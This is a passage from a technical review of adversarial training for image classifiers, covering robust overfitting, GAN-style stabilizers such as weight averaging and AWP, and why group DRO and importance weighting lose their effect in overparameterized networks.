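The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from before the decline. It changed how researchers compared training methods, because it could explain the apparent advantage of TRADES, a popular alternative to ordinary adversarial training. TRADES penalizes differences between a network's predictions on unaltered and attacked images. Its published robust error on CIFAR10, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial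 training reached 42.3% on the same architecture, under the same kind of 20-step attack.

Rice, Wong and Kolter concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent algorithmic improvements. Later tests with AutoAttack support this for TRADES. *RobustBench*, a public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists 53.42% accuracy under attack for the early-stopped network and 53.08% for TRADES, though the early-stopped network is wider.

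Choosing a checkpoint by its test error gives it an unfair advantage, because the test images then influence the result. The advantage was small in an experiment by Rice and colleagues. They set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training an 18-layer network, and its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

Standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Final robust error was 55.2% with a penalty on squared weights, 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 48.8% with cutout, which masks part of each image. Stronger versions prevented the decline only by making the network fit too poorly throughout training.

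### The learning rate and the balance between the players

On CIFAR10, robust overfitting starts soon after the learning rate drops. Wang and colleagues argue that the drop unbalances the min-max game, because it lets the learner fit finer detail while the attacker's strength stays the same.

One explanation for robust overfitting involves non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. Suppose an attack makes a training image of a cat look like a dog to the network by adding faint dog patterns. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit many such images. After the rate drops, it memorizes them and learns to associate these dog patterns with cats. An attacker can then make the network classify a test image of a dog as a cat by adding more dog patterns, which is easier than adding cat patterns.

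Several experiments support this account. Without a drop in the learning rate, robust test accuracy stayed roughly constant to the end of training. Overfitting followed a drop at any epoch, and larger drops made it worse. Wang and colleagues also saved attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. Without a drop, later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of them correctly, but after a drop they classified most of them correctly. Errors on test images also changed as predicted. If the network had mistaken many training cats for dogs before the drop, it mistook more test dogs for cats afterward.

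Robust overfitting also depended on the attacker's strength. It worsened as the perturbation limit rose from 0 to about 10/255, then eased as the limit rose to 20/255. A weak attacker adds few non-robust features to memorize, and a very strong one adds more than the learner can fit. Raising the limit only after the learning rate dropped also reduced the decline, though a limit of 16/255 hurt robustness.

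ReBAT instead weakens the learner by using a smaller drop in the learning rate and penalizing disagreement with a moving average of the network. The 18-layer network then reached 51.13% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training. This is good evidence that limiting how closely the network fits the training images prevents the decline, but weaker evidence that non-robust features cause it, because any explanation based on memorization predicts the same result.

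Rice and colleagues' experiments complicate the picture:

- On SVHN, robust overfitting began before the learning rate had dropped at all. However, training there started at 0.01, the rate that the CIFAR10 runs reached only after their first drop. A low rate may therefore matter more than the drop itself.
- Smoother schedules, such as a linear or cosine decay, didn't prevent overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than those from a sudden drop. The lower rate first improves robustness and only later harms it, and the balance account explains the harm better than the initial improvement.
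- Wider networks can fit more, but their best checkpoints were more robust. The gap between best and final checkpoints persisted at every width. If the trouble were simply a learner that is too strong for its attacker, widening the network should have hurt.

### Examples with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tested whether particular training examples cause robust overfitting. Under a strong attack, the network has a large loss on some training images and a small loss on others. Robust overfitting disappeared when Yu and colleagues removed the small-loss images during training, but it remained when they instead removed the large-loss images, starting at about epoch 100.

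The harmful images were mainly those whose loss had become small after the learning rate dropped. This agrees well with the balance account, since the network has just learned to fit these images. But small losses can't be harmful in themselves, because when the attack is weak, almost all training images have a small loss and robust overfitting hardly occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest that such images do damage only when the attack is supposed to be strong, but they don't explain how.

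They also tried to keep the small-loss images without letting the network fit them closely. One version of their method multiplies each loss ℓ below a threshold by a factor that brings it up to the threshold, which was 1.5 on CIFAR10:

$$\ell \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1.5}{\ell}\,\ell.$$

The factor also multiplies the gradient, so an image with a loss of 0.3 gets five times its usual learning rate. This partly reverses the drop in the learning rate for the images the network fits best. The threshold is less strict than "small loss" suggests. At a loss of 1.5, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 22%, so the group can include images the network still misclassifies.

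Under 20-step PGD, this version's accuracy barely fell, from 56.90% at the best checkpoint to 56.87% at the end. Under AutoAttack, however, its best accuracy was only 28.12%, against 47.99% for ordinary adversarial training. Most of the apparent gain came from resisting one kind of attack, so the stable PGD accuracy is weak evidence that this version prevents robust overfitting.

A second version, which perturbs the weights to raise the loss on the small-loss images, lost much less accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 50.70% and ended at 50.32%. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, an older method that perturbs the weights against all images did almost as well, at 50.09% and 49.85%, so targeting the small-loss images may add little. The removal experiment remains the best evidence for this account.

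### Label noise and too little data

Contrary to Yu and colleagues, Yinpeng Dong and co-workers attributed robust overfitting to large-loss images. The two views may partly describe the same images at different times, because an image can have a large loss until the network memorizes it. But if large-loss images were the main cause, removing them at epoch 100 should have helped.

A related explanation is label noise. An attacked image keeps its original label, but the perturbation may have changed the image enough that the label no longer fits. A network that memorizes such labels learns something false. Wang and colleagues object that label noise can't explain why ordinary training rarely overfits in this way. That objection is weaker if the attack creates the noise, since ordinary training has no attack.

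There is some evidence that attacks create label noise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images using their most robust network. They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Their preliminary results indicate that attacks during training can produce invalid images too. Methods that soften the labels also reduce robust overfitting. With one such method from Yinpeng Dong's group, tested by Wang and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.12% to 49.09%. But softer labels discourage the network from fitting any label closely, whether or not it is noisy, so this result doesn't show that noise causes the overfitting.

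Too little data is the most general explanation. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites proofs that robust learning can need far more labeled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. A shortage of data would explain a large gap between training and test error. If robustness to smaller perturbations takes less data, it would also explain why robust overfitting is weaker at small perturbation limits such as 2/255, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports. It can't explain the timing, because the amount of data doesn't change when the learning rate drops. Most plausibly, scarce data leaves room for harmful memorization, and a low learning rate lets the network memorize. Nobody has yet shown which memorized patterns are harmful.

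### Training on generated images

More data has reduced robust error much more than early stopping has. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier to the CIFAR10 training set. The extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping alone, with a best robust error of 40.2%. Robust error still varied widely late in training and averaged 47.1% over the last epochs, so they had to choose the checkpoint carefully.

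Images from diffusion models have since replaced most of this extra data. The results that Croce and colleagues list for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, show how much accuracy under AutoAttack has improved:

| Training data | Year | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 only | 2020 | 57.14% |
| CIFAR10 and extra images | 2020 | 65.87% |
| With images from a diffusion model | 2021 | 66.10% |
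| With images from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 70.69% |

The training methods differ too, so data may not account for the whole improvement.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this approach can go. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality. The resulting loss closely followed the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

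where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the images. When quality is high, the best use of extra computing power is to increase N and D at about the same rate, so a hundred times more computation calls for a network about ten times larger and ten times as many images.

By this measure, earlier record-holding networks were too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one with 267 million parameters had reached 70.69% with the same training computation. With more computation, a larger network trained on 300 million distinct generated images reached 73.71%.

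In nearly all the runs used to derive the formula, the network saw each image only once, so memorizing repeated images can't explain the remaining errors. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

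### Robust accuracy as of 2026

In May 2026, the highest CIFAR10 result in RobustBench for a limit of 8/255 was still 73.71%. The ranking may be missing newer work, since *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in this category, none from after 2024. The best ordinary networks reach close to 100% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR10 images.

On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with 50 million parameters. The same network classified 75.0% of unaltered images correctly. The test used 1,000 images, and the comparison excludes some models, so the best result may be higher.

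Some attacked images no longer match their labels, so 100% accuracy is not a reasonable expectation on these benchmarks. Three members of Bartoldson's team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked CIFAR10 images that their best network got wrong. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks. This is a rough estimate from three people, and the attack targeted the network, not them. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The network is about 17 percentage points below the human estimate in both cases.

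## Which GAN stabilizers carry over to adversarial training

Several techniques that stabilize GANs are also used to train robust classifiers, and some of them help. They can't help for the same reason, because in a GAN they counter rotation or exploding gradients, while robust overfitting is a failure of generalization.

### Weight averaging

GAN training and adversarial training both usually average the weights with the update θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ after every step, while training continues from the unaveraged weights θ. Averaging smooths out cycling, but if the weights drift steadily in one direction, the average lags behind them. For τ = 0.999, the lag is about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs on CIFAR10 with batches of 512 images.

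Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used these settings in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* and found that the averaged network still overfits after the learning rate drops, because older weights gradually lose their influence on the average. Averaging does raise peak robust accuracy. On CIFAR10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.41 points, or 0.73 points when training also used extra images. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time mattered less.

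Wang and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and the final checkpoint:

| Training method | 18-layer network: best | 18-layer network: final | Wide network: best | Wide network: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| Averaging and CutMix | 49.67% | 49.59% | 55.11% | 53.60% |
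| Averaging and distillation | 49.82% | 49.37% | 53.59% | 53.55% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% | 49.85% | 53.32% | 53.38% |

Averaging alone raised all four figures but didn't close the gap between best and final accuracy, which grew from 5.2 to 6.1 points for the 18-layer network. *MEAT* (2024) likewise found that robust accuracy falls as fast with averaging as without it. The ordinary baseline has hardly changed since Wang and colleagues' tests. *ExGrad* (2026) reports 51.84% for that baseline on the same wide architecture.

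The gap nearly closes when another method, such as CutMix or distillation, limits the overfitting. CutMix replaces part of each training image with part of another, and distillation trains the network to match the softer outputs of other trained networks. Rebuffi and colleagues explain why averaging works well with CutMix by treating the averaged network as an ensemble of networks from different times in training. An ensemble works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes, and overfitting makes the later members worse. Without averaging, CutMix peaked at about the same robust accuracy as ordinary random cropping, but with averaging it was 3.06 points better.

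The distillation result may be less dependable, because *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the same combination doesn't consistently prevent overfitting when the average's starting epoch or decay rate changes.

Other methods let the average influence training. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) frequently replaces the current weights with their average, much as Lookahead does in GANs. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) rescales the path the weights have taken and reports no drop from best to final accuracy under AutoAttack. The scaling factors became very small late in training, so the method probably works much like early stopping.

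A different explanation for the higher peak is that averaging moves the weights to a flatter part of the loss. Noisy gradient steps scatter the weights around the sides of a valley, and their average lies nearer the middle, where small changes in the weights change the loss less.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) aims for flatness directly by letting the adversary change the weights as well as the images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, write the problem as

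$$\min_w \ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|} \ \rho(w+v),$$

where ρ is the average loss under attack and v_l is the change to the weights w_l of layer l. For each batch, the method attacks the images, takes one ascent step on the weights, computes the learner's gradient at the perturbed weights, and applies it to the original ones. This adds about 8% to the training time. The limit is relative to the size of each layer because, in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged.

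If the weights may move by a distance r in any direction, then for small r

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}\rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + r\,\|\nabla\rho(w)\|.$$

Away from a minimum, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) penalizes the length of the learner's gradient, as consensus optimization does in GANs. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, and the leading term of the penalty becomes r²/2 times the largest curvature, where r is the radius of the weight perturbation. With r = 0.1, a curvature of 10 adds 0.05 to the loss and a curvature of 1,000 adds 5, so AWP favors a wide minimum over a narrow one with the same loss.

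In ordinary adversarial training, Wu, Xia and Wang found that the loss became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew. After 200 epochs, their 18-layer network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. A flat loss isn't enough for robustness, however. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods they compared, but not the best test accuracy, because the network had reached only 60% robust accuracy on its training images. Random weight perturbations had to be about as large as the weights to make the loss as flat as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) did with γ = 0.005, and at that size they damaged training.

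*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 20-step PGD on CIFAR10. AWP raised the best accuracy from 52.32% to 55.54% and the final accuracy from 45.08% to 54.64%, so most of its benefit comes from preventing the later decline. Some of the decline remained on SVHN, where accuracy fell from a best of 59.49% to a final 55.16%. Large weight perturbations also lowered the best accuracy, probably because resisting them used some of the network's capacity.

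Like the related method described earlier, their own version perturbs the weights only against small-loss images. In one CIFAR10 test it beat AWP by 4.3 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 0.8 points under an attack that targets the margin between classes. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore be specific to PGD.

### Input-gradient penalties

The R1 penalty in GANs flattens the discriminator around real images so that it stops pushing a correct generator away. In a classifier, a penalty on the slope with respect to the input limits what a small perturbation can do. To see the connection, let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image s. If the loss were exactly linear in the perturbation δ, an attacker could treat each pixel separately. Changing pixel i by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ would raise the loss by ε|gᵢ|, so

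$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,s+\delta) \;\approx\; L(\theta,s) + \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

With ε = 0.1 and a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5), the attack adds 0.45 to the loss. Minimizing the right-hand side requires no attack but does require differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this technique to Drucker and Le Cun's 1992 "double backpropagation" and notes that related penalties stabilize Wasserstein GANs. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) derives such a penalty from one-step adversarial training.

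The form of the penalty depends on which changes the attacker can make. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (2020) applies the same expansion to attacks that deform an image, and penalizes the gradient with respect to the deformation. R1 instead uses the squared slope, which fits random noise. Huang and colleagues note that Roth and co-workers showed R1 approximates adding such noise to the real images. The first-order effects of random noise are positive as often as negative, so they average out and leave a squared term. The first-order term remains under attack because an attacker always chooses the harmful direction.

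For the earlier loss δ + wδ(1 − δ), the penalty makes the learner lower w, which training with FGSM, the one-step attack, never does. The slope at δ = 0 is 1 + w, so with ε = 1 the penalized loss is also 1 + w, and the learner reduces it by lowering w. But the penalty depends on the slope only at the original image. For the loss wδ², that slope is zero for every w, so the penalty misses the worst-case loss, which is w.

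The error of the linear approximation grows with ε², so penalties should compare best with adversarial training when perturbations are small. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested this on ImageNet with a pretrained Swin Transformer. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Unaltered | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
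|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty's accuracy came within half a point of adversarial training's at the smallest attack limit and within 4.5 points at the largest, and it took 63% of the computing time. The comparison may favor the penalty at the smaller limits, because the adversarial training used attacks of 4/255 throughout. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

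At a GAN's solution, the discriminator gives all real images the same score, so the R1 penalty can fall to zero without making the discriminator worse. But a classifier has to change its output between classes, and both the penalty and adversarial training lower its accuracy on unaltered images by six to seven points.

The penalty also needs smooth activation functions. With the penalty, a 50-layer residual network reached only 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack using ReLU activations, but 30.00% using the smooth GeLU. Adversarial training reached 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GeLU. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so gradient descent on the slope isn't guaranteed to work. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate.

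This may explain part of a disagreement in the literature. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) claimed that its method was competitive with adversarial training and scaled to ImageNet, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say earlier penalties were not competitive on ImageNet. The 2019 results also predate AutoAttack, so they come from tests with other attacks.

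Properties other than a small slope also help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in each image, without penalizing the size of the gradients. It reached 35.02% at a limit of 4/255, well below the result with the penalty but far above that of ordinary training.

### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization limits the slope everywhere instead of penalizing it at the training images. Suppose that every layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 1. On CIFAR10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image, a perturbation of 8/255 per value has a length of at most

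$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

The vector of class scores can then move by at most 1.74, and the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times that, or 2.46. If the correct class's score is more than 2.46 above every other score, no permitted perturbation can change the predicted class.

In a GAN, the limit on slope only has to stop the discriminator from becoming extremely steep. In a classifier, the limit has to be small relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes, and it applies even to inputs that no attacker can reach from a real image. A network may struggle to achieve large leads under this limit. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks* includes penalties on both the average and the largest slope. It uses the largest slope in its generalization proofs but turns off that penalty when defending against attacks.

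### Extragradient, optimistic and two-timescale updates

A limited literature search found no direct test of extragradient or optimistic updates in adversarial training. The nearest comparison, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), covers only ordinary optimizers for the learner. On CIFAR10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, adversarially trained networks kept 45% accuracy with momentum and 34% with RMSprop. The choice of optimizer matters, but neither of these accounts for the adversary's next update.

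Methods that correct rotation probably help adversarial training little. If the attack finds the exact worst perturbation from scratch at every step, the learner follows the gradient of the worst-case loss Φ wherever that gradient exists. With small enough steps, Φ keeps falling, so the learner can't cycle as a generator does against a lagging discriminator. Mądry and colleagues observed a steady fall in training loss against a recomputed PGD attack, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it. An inexact attack could still jump between perturbations as the weights change, and the loss may rise at a jump.

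Extragradient can do worse than ordinary gradient descent in adversarial training. An example is the loss xδ with δ between −1 and 1, whose worst-case value is |x|, starting at x = 0.05 with a step size of 0.1. If the worst δ is recomputed for each gradient, ordinary descent alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. Extragradient first takes a look-ahead step to −0.05, where the worst perturbation is δ = −1, and the gradient from that point moves x from 0.05 to 0.15. The next update returns x to 0.05 and the cycle repeats, so the worst-case loss reaches 0.15 instead of staying at 0.05. Shorter steps reduce the error of both methods. With a ten-step attack, extragradient would also need 22 backpropagations per update instead of 11, because the look-ahead weights need a separate attack.

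"Free" adversarial training would be a better test of GAN stabilizers because it carries each perturbation over to the next update, so the perturbation can lag behind the model.

In adversarial training, the closest equivalent of a faster adversary is an attack with more steps, which protects against catastrophic overfitting. Lowering the model's learning rate is less useful than in GANs, because the attack is recomputed at each update and doesn't need time to catch up. On CIFAR10, a lower learning rate also eventually leads to robust overfitting.

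### Good samples and worst inputs

GANs and adversarial training also have different requirements for the finished model. GAN users keep the generator and discard the discriminator, so averaging works well enough if the images are good. A few bad images barely affect the FID.

A robust classifier can still be attacked after training, and a single successful perturbation causes an error. Averaging or smoothing therefore helps only if the resulting network withstands attacks designed for it. On CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 64.2% of images correctly when the seven-step attack was computed on an independently trained copy, but only 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients. Tests of an averaged classifier have to compute the attack on the averaged weights, because perturbations made for the unaveraged network could overstate its robustness.

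## Why group DRO fails in overparameterized networks

Group DRO can fail even though its adversary only has to weight a handful of groups, which is much easier than finding the worst perturbation of an image. A network with enough parameters can drive every group's training loss to zero and still do badly on new examples from one of the groups.

### The objective and the algorithm

Suppose the training data fall into m groups, and let L_g(x) be the average loss on group g of a network with weights x. The objective is

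$$\min_x \max_g L_g(x) \;=\; \min_x \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(x),$$

where the group weights q are nonnegative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and the adversary can put all the weight on that term.

The algorithm alternates between the two players. The adversary multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its loss and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learner then takes a descent step on the weighted loss:

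$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g(x)}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h(x)}}, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta_x \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(x).$$

In practice, both updates use minibatches. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1.2 and 0.2, a step size of η_q = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 1.105 per step. After 50 steps, the harder group has 99.3% of the weight. An earlier algorithm by Oren and co-workers instead picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang, who introduced the gradual update in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found the earlier algorithm unstable in some settings. Training with the gradual update takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It requires a group label for every training example, but the finished network doesn't use these labels.

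### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A second sentence with a word such as "never" usually contradicts the first. The smallest group consists of the 1,521 examples, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

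They fine-tuned a 50-layer residual network on the images and BERT, a language model, on the sentences. The table gives test accuracy on average and on the worst group:

| Dataset and regularization | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
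| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard regularization, group DRO and ordinary training both reached at least 99% accuracy on every group of training examples. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO did little or no better than ordinary training on the worst test group. The paper reports no improvement on Waterbirds either, but its own figures show a gain of 17 points there.

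The strong penalty on squared weights was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, enough to stop the networks from fitting all their training data. Group DRO then did far better on the worst group, while ordinary training did worse than before. A network that can't fit all its data must make some errors, and errors on 1.2% of the images barely raise the average loss, which is what ordinary training minimizes. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

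### When every training example fits

The worst-case objective is nearly the same for all networks that fit all their training data. If group g makes up a share p_g of the data, its loss is at most the average loss divided by p_g. In Waterbirds, an average training loss of 0.0001 therefore guarantees that no group's loss exceeds about 0.009. So ordinary training has almost solved the min-max problem too, and the adversary can raise the loss only slightly by reweighting the groups.

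The remaining problem is the gap between training and test loss, a failure of generalization like robust overfitting. This gap varies between groups. Even with the strong penalty, the group DRO network's accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

### Why weights stop mattering

Importance weighting, an alternative that gives small groups a larger fixed weight from the start, also loses its effect in a network that can fit every training example. Logistic regression illustrates why.

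Suppose 95 examples of one class lie at −1 on a line and 5 examples of another class lie at 1. The model gives position s the score ws + b and predicts the second class wherever the score is positive, so the boundary is at −b/w. Once the model separates the classes, it can always lower the loss by scaling up w and b, so w grows forever. When w is large, the average loss is approximately

$$e^{-w}\left(0.95\,e^{b} + 0.05\,e^{-b}\right).$$

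This is lowest at b = ½ log(0.05/0.95) ≈ −1.47, which puts the boundary at 1.47/w, on the minority's side of the midpoint. If each class has half the total weight, the boundary is at 0. Weighting therefore moves the boundary by about 0.29 at w = 5, 0.15 at w = 10 and 0.015 at w = 100.

In general, let m be an example's margin, meaning the score in favor of its correct class. A weight of q turns a loss of e^(−m) into

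$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log q)},$$

so it has the same effect as subtracting log q from the margin. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only 5.5, while the margins grow without limit.

The boundary settles midway between the nearest examples of the two classes, which is the maximum-margin solution. It depends on where the examples lie, not on their number or weights, as long as the weights are positive. Small groups suffer because a few examples cover less of a group's range. Suppose the two classes meet at 0 and each spreads evenly over a distance of 1 on its own side. The nearest of 95 majority examples lies about 0.01 from 0 on average, and the nearest of 5 minority examples about 0.17. The midpoint misclassifies about 8% of new minority examples and almost no majority examples, whatever the weights.

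Training can take extremely long to reach this limit, because w grows only with the logarithm of the training time. In the first example, the unweighted boundary takes about 1,600 times as long to reach 0.1 as to reach 0.2. Weights can therefore still matter when training stops.

### Evidence from deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of importance weights also fades in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. The effect also faded when 5% of the training images had the wrong label, because the network could still fit them all.

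They also compared individual predictions. Networks trained with different loss weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random initialization agreed on 78%. This comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, and votes vary less than single runs. It still suggests that changing the loss weights had little lasting effect.

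The effect of importance weights can take far longer than a typical training run to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases with the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A penalty on the network's squared parameters restored some of the effect because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Residual networks with batch normalization also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs, for reasons that remain unclear.

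In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the fading through the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to select one particular solution among the many that fit the data. Their analysis also covers weights that the model learns during training.

### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so a result about fixed weights doesn't cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to changing weights. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.

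The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient for each example is a multiple of its input vector, so however the example weights change, training can only add combinations of the input vectors to the starting parameters. If these vectors are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore reaches the same solution, although the weights affect the path and speed of training.

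Zhai and colleagues prove that the training error does go to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at a positive value. Group DRO can meet this condition. The ratio of two groups' weights after many steps is

$$\frac{q_1}{q_2} = \frac{q_1^{(0)}}{q_2^{(0)}}\exp\Big(\eta_q \sum_t \big(L_1^{(t)} - L_2^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

If both losses shrink by at least a fixed factor per step, the sum is finite and the ratio converges. In a small test on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

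For linear models with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but under the same conditions their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. For networks with squared loss, the difference between the reweighted and ordinary networks' predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. Zhai and colleagues couldn't extend the logistic result to wide networks without regularization, because their proof approximates the network by a linear model, which fails when the parameters grow without limit.

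A weak penalty on the distance from the starting weights doesn't change the result much. If a wide network trained with squared loss and this penalty still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary unpenalized training by at most a constant times √ε. In the six-image test, all three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different solutions but no longer fitted the training data perfectly.

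These theorems describe linear models or extremely wide networks that are trained indefinitely. This may be why group DRO could gain 17 points on Waterbirds even though the network fitted its training data. The theory makes it unwise to rely on such a gain, but it doesn't rule one out in a finite run.

Extra parameters don't always make a model less robust. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin et al., 2024) analyzes a regression model whose inputs all shift by a random amount that doesn't depend on the input. Adding parameters lowers the model's loss under this shift. The setting has no groups or misleading features, so the result doesn't contradict the failure on Waterbirds.

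### Regularization and group adjustments

Strong regularization makes the loss weights matter again by forcing the network to leave some examples poorly fitted. But as Byrd and Lipton point out, the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no principled way to choose it. In practice, people tune it on validation data with group labels.

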